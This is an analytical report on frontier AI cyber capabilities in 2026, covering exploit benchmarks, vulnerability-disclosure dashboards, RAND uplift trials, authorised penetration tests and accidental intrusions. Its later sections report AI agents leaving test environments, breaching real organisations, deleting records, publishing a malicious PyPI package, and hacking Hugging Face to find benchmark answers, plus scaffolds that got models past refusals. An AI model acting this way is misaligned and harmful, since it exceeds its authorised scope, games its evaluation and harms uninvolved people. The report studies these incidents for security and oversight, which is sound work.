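*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index to estimate the size of the jump. Scores on the index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), so it scored in April what the trend predicted for about November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

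An index is less sensitive than a single benchmark to the quirks of one test, but it can't remove a weakness that many of its tests share. This index includes ExploitGym with protections off and AISI's ranges without defenders. The 7 months therefore describe progress on tests, and do not mean that attacks on real companies will succeed 7 months sooner than they otherwise would.

### Finding flaws

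Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted serious CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

The rise in CVEs fits the timing of Mythos Preview's release, but spending on searches rose at the same time, and longer searches find more flaws. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, although the successful run cost less than $50. If a company that used to spend $1,000 a month on searching its code gets $100,000 of credits, it will probably find more flaws even with last year's model. The rise is good evidence that AI-assisted searching works at scale, but it doesn't separate the new model's effect from that of the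 extra spending.

A cleaner comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. Carlini and colleagues came fairly close by running each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, though a run may not have cost the same for every model. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, and neither older model took full control of any. Taken at face value, the test suggests that the new model was about twice as good at causing crashes and far better at exploiting them.

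Several Glasswing partners were enthusiastic. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, but this claim also covered OpenAI's models. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than it would expect from human testers.

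These are experienced security teams working on their own code, so their opinion has some value. But Anthropic chose them and gave them credits, and most of their statements don't include a comparison with what an older model would have found with the same effort.

Firefox is the best-documented case. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks early in 2026. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin puts Mozilla's monthly security fixes at about 25 in 2025, about 65 in February and March with Opus 4.6 and a new scaffold, and 423 in April. He concludes that the scaffold and the model were both large factors. That seems right, although Mozilla's effort may also have changed.

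The result for curl, which billions of devices use to transfer data, was very different. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code before Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counts one as a low-severity flaw and the other four as false positives, though one of those four was a real bug with no security consequences. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had.

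Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. That may be true, but there were still flaws left to find. A later curl release fixed 18, four of medium and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, discovered one that dated from 2001 and so was already in the code when Mythos Preview analyzed it.

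AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, the ability to find such flaws was less exclusive than the April announcement implied, and cheap models running in parallel could do a lot of the work. However, recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding one in a program with thousands of files. The flaws AISLE found in curl are stronger evidence, because nobody knew about them beforehand.

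Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It sees the practical advantage in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. The ability to write exploits helps with discovery, because a model can use an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. This would help attackers as much as defenders.

### Checking, reporting and patching

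When a model flags a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that no fix exists, and write a report for the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then have to design and release a patch, and users have to install it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with running totals for flaws that all its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as valid. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws. Anthropic says human review limits the rate.

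The share of reported flaws with a patch grew from 6 per cent on 22 May to 12 per cent in November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the May figures as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch also grew, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that own their code can move faster. Anthropic says users of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7, largely because they were fixing their own software.

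The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the reviewed findings, but under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers will not fix, for instance because the code is rarely reachable. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

Severity ratings look even less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for only 62 per cent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

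Delay also wastes work. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found 18 flaws with patches that predated Anthropic's report. VulnCheck also noted that AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Minor findings take up time too. The blog post *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a different AI scan whose findings were so trivial that the curl project was considering leaving the scheme.

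The bottleneck affects defenders more than attackers. An attacker also has to separate real flaws from false alarms, but can stop at the first exploit that works. Attackers also don't have to write reports or wait for maintainers. Defenders have to get through the whole list. Although the dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, Brindle isn't protected until the contractor installs it.

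### The dispute over hype

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests, the released version of Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5.

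Some results in ExploitGym support the sceptics. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the agent used the flaw it was given. If any route counts, as it would for an attacker, Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets and GPT-5.5 into 210. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

But GPT-5.5's quiet launch does not show that such abilities are harmless. Wang and colleagues had turned off its safety filters. When OpenAI's default filters were on and nobody tried to get around them, they stopped the agent before its first action in 88 per cent of cases, and the agent made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, also points to slow adoption and undetected attacks.

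A post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true". It also criticizes Anthropic for withholding details and expecting people to trust it. The first criticism is fair about discovery, since nobody has shown that Mythos has a large advantage at a fixed budget, but it does not address the evidence on exploits. The second is weaker now, because by November the dashboard listed flaws that outsiders can check in Linux, OpenSSL, the PostgreSQL database and many other programs.

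The record-keeping has been poor, though. Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the detailed ledger listed 202. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reported flaws, after finding many duplicates.

In April, Wiblin described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He now thinks this was overstated, because a model might find serious flaws in every major system and still be unable to string enough of them together to get in, as happened with the remote attacks on Linux. He still thinks AI has become a huge issue for computer security, and the exploit results support that view.

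### Later models

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April, did not lead for long. Its successor, Mythos 5, came out in June and was modestly better. Epoch AI lists scores on Irregular's CyScenarioBench of 29 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37 per cent for Mythos 5; GPT-6 Astra later scored 59 per cent. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable, so Astra completed about twice as many of these tasks as Mythos Preview.

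In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. On 6 October, Anthropic widened access by opening three tiers for qualifying security professionals. The tiers include the newer Mythos 5.1.

The failures from April and May are therefore weak evidence about what agents cannot do in December. A newer model might well exploit some of the Linux flaws that Mythos Preview could not. But even GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges.

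## A randomised trial of novices with AI help

The tests so far mostly measure what a model can do on its own. Criminals can also use a model as a helper, so it matters how much more an unskilled person can do with AI than without it. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure this in a randomised trial, which found little clear benefit from the chatbots of 2025. RAND later gave the same tasks to an AI agent, which solved them all.

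### How the trial worked

Uplift is usually measured as the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. If 28 per cent of people complete a task with AI and 10 per cent complete it without, the uplift is 18 percentage points, and success is 2.8 times as common with AI. A rise from 60 to 78 per cent is also an uplift of 18 points, but success is only 1.3 times as common.

The people with AI must also be similar to the people without it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 73 per cent of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of 958 teams without. But nobody assigned the agents to teams at random, so the teams with agents may have been more skilled or determined to begin with.

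*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, and the other half, the control group, did not. Some participants were novices, and the rest were "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those with access used them as chatbots.

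The tasks were three attack chains, one easier than the others, covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each chain was a series of questions, so RAND could measure how far people got as well as whether they finished. Participants had eight hours.

### What people achieved with a chatbot

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

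Most of the estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but they can be estimated roughly from the size of the trial. If half the participants were novices, there were about 39 novices with AI and 39 without. If 38 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second finished the easiest chain, the 95 per cent interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to 38 points, which includes both no benefit and a very large one. RAND would have needed hundreds of people in each group, and possibly more than a thousand, to detect an uplift of 5 points reliably. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that AI helps novices more than it helps technical people.

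The difference in speed was not significant either, and it covers only people who finished. AI may have enabled some slow participants to finish who would otherwise have failed. Including them would make the AI group look slower, so the true gain in speed could be larger than the trial suggests.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, but did not help equally with everything that followed.

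Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals slowed them down but cannot be the main reason for the failures, because nearly all of the participants who had no refusals also failed the harder chains.

A more likely reason is that a chatbot leaves most of the work to the user, who has to describe what is on the screen, choose between the model's suggestions, run the commands and notice when something has gone wrong. A novice who had reached an employee's machine at Brindle might get pages of output from a single command and not know which line to show the chatbot. Later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so mistakes add up. That would explain why the chatbot helped less after the first questions.

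Inexperience with AI may have made this worse. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies. One expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

### An agent tries the same tasks

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the person in charge did little except deal with stuck processes.

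One model also found and used progress that a different model had left behind on the target. RAND takes this as a warning that agents could exploit the remains of earlier break-ins. At least one attempt therefore did not start from scratch, so the times and costs may be slightly too low.

Almost all the novices with a chatbot had failed in eight hours at harder challenges that the agent solved in less than an hour. This suggests that the novice had been the weak part of the pair, since an agent does not need a novice to relay messages.

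However, the models were also newer. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks models could handle would have more than tripled between August 2025 and April 2026. RAND's comparison cannot separate this improvement from the effect of removing the person. Running one of the 2025 models as an agent on the same challenges would help separate the two. Either way, by April 2026 these tasks no longer required a skilled human.

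Such a change is easier in hacking than in fields that involve physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 novices, found that 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. A coding agent could not have taken over from the participants, because somebody had to handle the samples.

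The chatbot trial was out of date by the time RAND published its results on 28 May 2026. The trial had ended in January, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. The follow-up, which describes AI capabilities as of April, came out four weeks after the first study. Officials who read the first study in May might have concluded that novices were not much of a threat, although a product that could do the whole task was already on sale.

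Paskov and colleagues' interviews suggest that this will keep happening. Researchers can run a new model on a benchmark in a day, but a new trial needs new participants. The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed more refusals from what was supposed to be the same model. Another pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, while people deciding whether to release a model often want to know how well others will use it in a few years. Rerunning a trial's tasks with each new agent, as RAND did, is an easy way to notice that the results are out of date, but it does not show what a novice would do with the agent.

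### What a person adds to an agent

Someone who supervises an agent does not need to know how to carry out each step, but still has to decide what to try and when to stop. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of ordinary Claude Code use and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

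Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested this arrangement on hacking in a trial reported in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of *penetration testing*, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. In each pair, one person chosen at random was allowed to use Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model that the researchers picked partly because it seldom refused such work. Everyone had eight hours to explore an identical copy of a network whose internal part could not be reached directly from outside. There was no single flag to find, so participants had to choose their own targets and judge what counted as a result.

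Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent demonstrated a weakness on an internal machine, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 24 to 76 points, ignoring the pairing. People with the agent also averaged 15.3 confirmed findings, against 5.6 for the others, although someone working without AI had the best individual score. This is much clearer evidence of uplift than RAND's trial provides, but the participants had experience of this work, the model was newer and the task was different.

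Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a person. It made 22 findings, more than the average participant in either group, but none on an internal machine. The researchers take this as a sign that people and agents achieve more together. One run is weak evidence for that, since 7 of the 20 people who supervised the same agent also made no findings on an internal machine.

The records of what people did are more convincing. The agent working alone kept working on one web application, which produced plenty of findings but no way further in. A participant whose agent had stalled on the same application directed it to another application, and from there the agent reached the internal network. In a different session, the agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking and it got in. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

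RAND's follow-up hardly required this kind of judgement, because the challenges had known answers. Such judgement may also matter less with a stronger model than the one Yu and colleagues used.

People were worse at keeping the agent under control. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent acted at least once against a machine or network outside the authorised scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. A real attacker has no authorised scope, but an agent that acts against machines its user didn't mean to target could still reveal the attack.

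### From the tasks to real attacks

RAND's researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, so a stuck process was worth restarting. A novice attacking a real company does not know whether there is a way in, and so may give up too early, like the participant who believed the agent, or waste days on a network with no usable flaw.

The challenges also had no active defender. Sperisen and colleagues called for tests with one because they expected models to solve ranges of passive systems soon. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy confirmed this expectation (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

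No one in the trial risked arrest, either. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, from June 2026, shows how much this can matter. It describes an attacker who supervised Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex much as RAND's researchers supervised their agent, with instructions as vague as "recon this". The agents researched the targets, wrote exploits and collected data, and he broke into at least 14 companies.

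This is good evidence that an unskilled person with an agent can get into some real companies. It does not give a success rate, because the article does not say how many other companies he tried or how well the 14 had protected themselves. The logs also contain no confirmation that he made any money. He had copied his agents onto a server that belonged to someone else, and its owner found them and gave the files to researchers. He had also asked Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name. The agents made up for his lack of technical skill but not for his carelessness. (Another operator, whose agents attacked 1,200 websites at low cost, comes up later.)

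Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August that Cisco Talos, a security research group, had examined a larger collection of logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. Talos found that existing skill still had a large effect on what people achieved. Novices could produce working malicious tools but struggled to improve or update them, while skilled users built very effective systems.

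This seems to conflict with hints from RAND's easiest chain and the hacking contest that AI helps weaker people most. In the contest, lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage from agents. The tasks may explain the difference. If a test measures only whether people finish, AI can't improve the result of a technical participant who would have finished an easy challenge anyway. A real operation has no maximum score, so a skilled attacker can use the same agent to attempt something much more ambitious.

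RAND compared AI with no AI, but real criminals also have the ready-made scripts that Hughes and colleagues described. Someone with a good script for Brindle's remote-access program gains little from an agent that writes another one. An agent helps more when no script exists yet, or when the available one fails on the target's configuration.

Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That is plausible for a company like Brindle, but the RAND studies give much less reason to expect the same at a company that patches quickly and has a security team.

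Neither RAND study measured how much AI helps defenders. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that helps security analysts sort through emails that employees report as suspicious. Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many genuine threats per minute as those without. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, and sorting emails is only a small part of defending a company. This measure of speed also can't be compared with RAND's 18 points, which measure how many people finish. To learn which side gains more, researchers would have to put human attackers and defenders on the same network, vary which side has AI, and count how many attacks succeed.

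## Test agents on live networks

The ranges, benchmarks and trials described so far used systems prepared for testing. Researchers have also let agents attack live networks with the owner's permission. In 2026, agents broke into several real companies by accident, during tests that should not have reached them. Many of the weaknesses the agents exploited were ordinary, and hardly anyone counted the targets they failed to break into.

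### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents test the same live network at a large research university. The network has about 8,000 hosts on 12 subnets, roughly 400 times as many as The Last Ones. The university scans for vulnerabilities every month, enforces strict patching, and requires intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems. Participants received an ordinary student's account, so they did not start as complete outsiders.

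The professionals could work for up to ten hours over four days. The Stanford-led team tested six existing agents and its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents. When a scan finds something interesting, a sub-agent investigates it while the others continue. A separate module checks each finding before submission. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout. The other used a mix of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the supervisor, and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

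Each finding earned points for its severity and its technical difficulty, and testers lost some of the difficulty points if they had only confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. These are the results for the agents that found anything, with the highest- and lowest-ranked professionals for comparison:

| Tester | Rank | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
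| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 13 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second, and its rank does not depend much on the scoring formula. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings. But each system had only one run, and the next two professionals were close behind, with 90.0 and 85.8 points, so another run could easily have changed the order.

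The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. The study's abstract gives the second-place result and also mentions a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of a different version, which came seventh. Neither ARTEMIS price includes the researcher who watched the agent throughout or the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network at the same time. Lin and colleagues did not test the autonomous testing tools sold by XBOW.

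ARTEMIS raised far more false alarms than the professionals. Of the 22 submissions from its two versions, 7 were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, the agent reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed. An attacker's agent that makes this mistake would waste its next steps trying to use access it does not have.

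Graphical interfaces were a more general problem for ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in the browser. ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported some minor faults in the same program and moved on. But working from the command line helped it elsewhere. Six professionals found a flaw in the management page of one server, but none found the same flaw on an older server because their browsers refused to load its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server.

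Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so they concluded that the agent had trouble recognising what to look for but could carry out the attack once it had that information. This fits the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which a stalled agent made progress again after a person gave it a hint.

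The best professionals also tended to investigate further after finding a flaw, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. That is a reasonable way to earn points for findings, but an attack chain depends on following up the first success. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can find ways into a large, messy network than that they can then reach the data an attacker wants.

### What puzzle scores missed

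The study also tested two scaffolds running GPT-5, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent, on both puzzles and a live network. On Cybench, a set of CTF tasks, ARTEMIS solved 48.6 per cent and CyAgent solved 45.9 per cent, a difference Lin and colleagues put down to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent.

Changing the model instead of the scaffold had a similarly surprising result. CyAgent solved more of Cybench with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 (35 per cent), but did slightly worse on the live network. Each system was run only once, which is too little to establish which model is the better hacker, but the result suggests that CTF scores are a poor guide to which system will do best on a real network.

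A likely reason is how long each agent kept working. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, although thousands of machines remained. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which Lin and colleagues scored the first ten. It keeps a task list, summarises its progress and restarts with a cleared memory, so it can keep going. A puzzle on one host is too short for these features to matter. A criminal using the same model without such a scaffold might therefore get much less out of it than the study's best result implies.

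The scaffold also affected whether models refused the task. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused outright, but ARTEMIS got the same underlying models to do it.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the test had no active defender, as on AISI's ranges. The network was also fairly easy to attack, since every professional found at least one critical flaw. But the models date from 2025, and an agent built on a late-2026 model would probably do better.

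### AISI tests its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise, a two-week search for unsafe settings in the cloud platform that AISI's own researchers use. The agents attacked a staging copy, which had the same settings and alarms as the real platform but no users or real data. They started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work.

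AISI's engineers used three methods. The easiest to start was a coding agent that only read the source code. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. The most experienced engineers had to sort them out, so this method ended up needing the most human work. An autonomous agent running on the copy gave more useful results, and so did a security researcher who approved an agent's every action.

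Both methods uncovered the same unsafe setting, which let an ordinary user reach other users' data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. This is good evidence that agents can find a route nobody planted, in a system run by people who know security. But the agents had an insider's access from the start, which an outside attacker would first have to gain.

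A basic commercial alerting system on the copy flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials and some unexpected traffic. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published the results of a similar exercise it ran with AISI.

The authorised tests could not show whether anyone would have acted on such alerts in time, because the owners were expecting the agents.

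### Real companies that nobody meant to attack

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each disclosed that agents taking cyber tests had gone outside the test environment and acted against real people or organisations. Meta reported similar cases, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The targets had no warning, so their defences worked as usual.

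Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

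In all of these runs, the task was a CTF challenge, and the prompt wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. In four runs, the model attacked the same company, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and deleted some records.

In another incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, where a page meant for developers exposed login details. The model stopped when it realised that the company was real. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run, the model usually carried on, so the original stop may have been chance.

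Weak passwords and services that required no password were enough for the three incidents in the July report, and none required a complex exploit. The incidents are therefore evidence that basic hacking skills transfer to real companies, but not that the exploit-writing skill Mythos Preview showed on benchmarks does.

At least as important, the two organisations Anthropic could reach had detected nothing when it contacted them on 27 July. The runs had lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. For these two organisations, AISI's undefended ranges were apparently fairly realistic in this respect.

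The remaining incident involved a stronger defence. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers get their software. The site's sign-up requirements slowed the model but did not stop it. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the company's credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a database.

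People resisted the agents better than software did in the incident at AISI. The project maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, and according to AISI, a member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI itself took longer to notice the agents' activity, which began on 25 July. Its security team spotted unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and then shut down every run within an hour.

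### Inside Hugging Face

The most serious accident was an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. While OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark, agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents shared stolen credentials and working methods through notes, so later runs could build on earlier ones.

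The agents began with user credentials left exposed on the internet. They then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' commands, eventually on 41 production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of machines). They also downloaded four private code repositories.

This is much stronger evidence of transfer than Anthropic's cases. The agents found flaws in a technology company's systems, used them to get in, and moved through an unfamiliar network. They still depended on ordinary mistakes. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes a shared account that had full administrator rights because of a setup error. Once the agents had its credentials, they controlled several clusters without another exploit. noze concludes that the attack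 owed more to such errors than to flaws in code, which seems right for how the agents spread through the network but not for how they got in.

Hugging Face's detailed timeline, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. Failed attempts should give defenders their best chance to detect an attack. Some of the actions took place on other companies' systems, but those that reached Hugging Face left many traces.

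Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals, but nobody connected the signals or treated them as urgent while the attack was running, according to noze's summary. The busiest day, with 7,677 actions, was a Saturday. An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually flagged the intrusion, and staff cut the agents' network access on the Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that serious alerts would now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face lost a weekend even with a security team, and Brindle, with its part-time contractor, could lose much more time.

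Some defences held. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent had working credentials for one machine, but the system denied its attempts to read secrets from the wider cluster. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI's report does not make clear who closed the proposal, so it is hard to know whether a defender stopped it. Agents also ran code inside a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company. They did not compromise Modal's underlying platform, but it is unclear how hard they tried.

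The limited damage is poor evidence that the defences worked. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected with the benchmark or a related one. They made their potentially destructive requests to the cloud service in a trial mode, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", whereas a ransomware gang with the same access would have been.

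The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and its staff misjudged an early warning. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning. The staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run could continue. On 19 July, agents adapted a published exploit for a recently disclosed Linux flaw to one of OpenAI's machines and gained full control of it. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An alert that day led OpenAI to shut the tests down.

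The Linux case matters for the transfer gap because agents recognised an n-day, a known flaw, on a machine in use rather than on a copy prepared for a benchmark, and got an exploit to work on it. They did not have to write the exploit from scratch, but an attacker who can download one does not have to either.

When Hugging Face's investigators asked Claude models to analyse the attack logs, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between investigating an exploit and launching one. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had tested, and ran it on their own machines. It did in hours what would usually have taken days. Safeguards slowed the defenders in this incident but not the attacking agents, because OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test.

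### Were the models "rogue"?

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure, since its models had been told that everything was a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also put the main fault in the way outside companies build tests. But Anthropic later withdrew part of its defence, finding that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. "Rogue" is misleading if it implies that the models had aims of their own, because Anthropic found that its models pursued only the assigned task, but "operational failure" is too mild for a model that keeps attacking despite signs that the target is real.

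### The targets nobody counted

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure mainly reflects how rarely a test went wrong in this way. It is not a success rate for attacks, because most of the other runs presumably never attacked a real organisation.

Anthropic's report counts only cases where agents gained access to real organisations, so a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many other organisations they attacked and failed to enter. Breaking into three organisations would be a 50 per cent success rate if agents attacked six, but 1 per cent if they attacked 300. The published evidence is compatible with both. OpenAI's report mentions unsuccessful attacks but does not count them.

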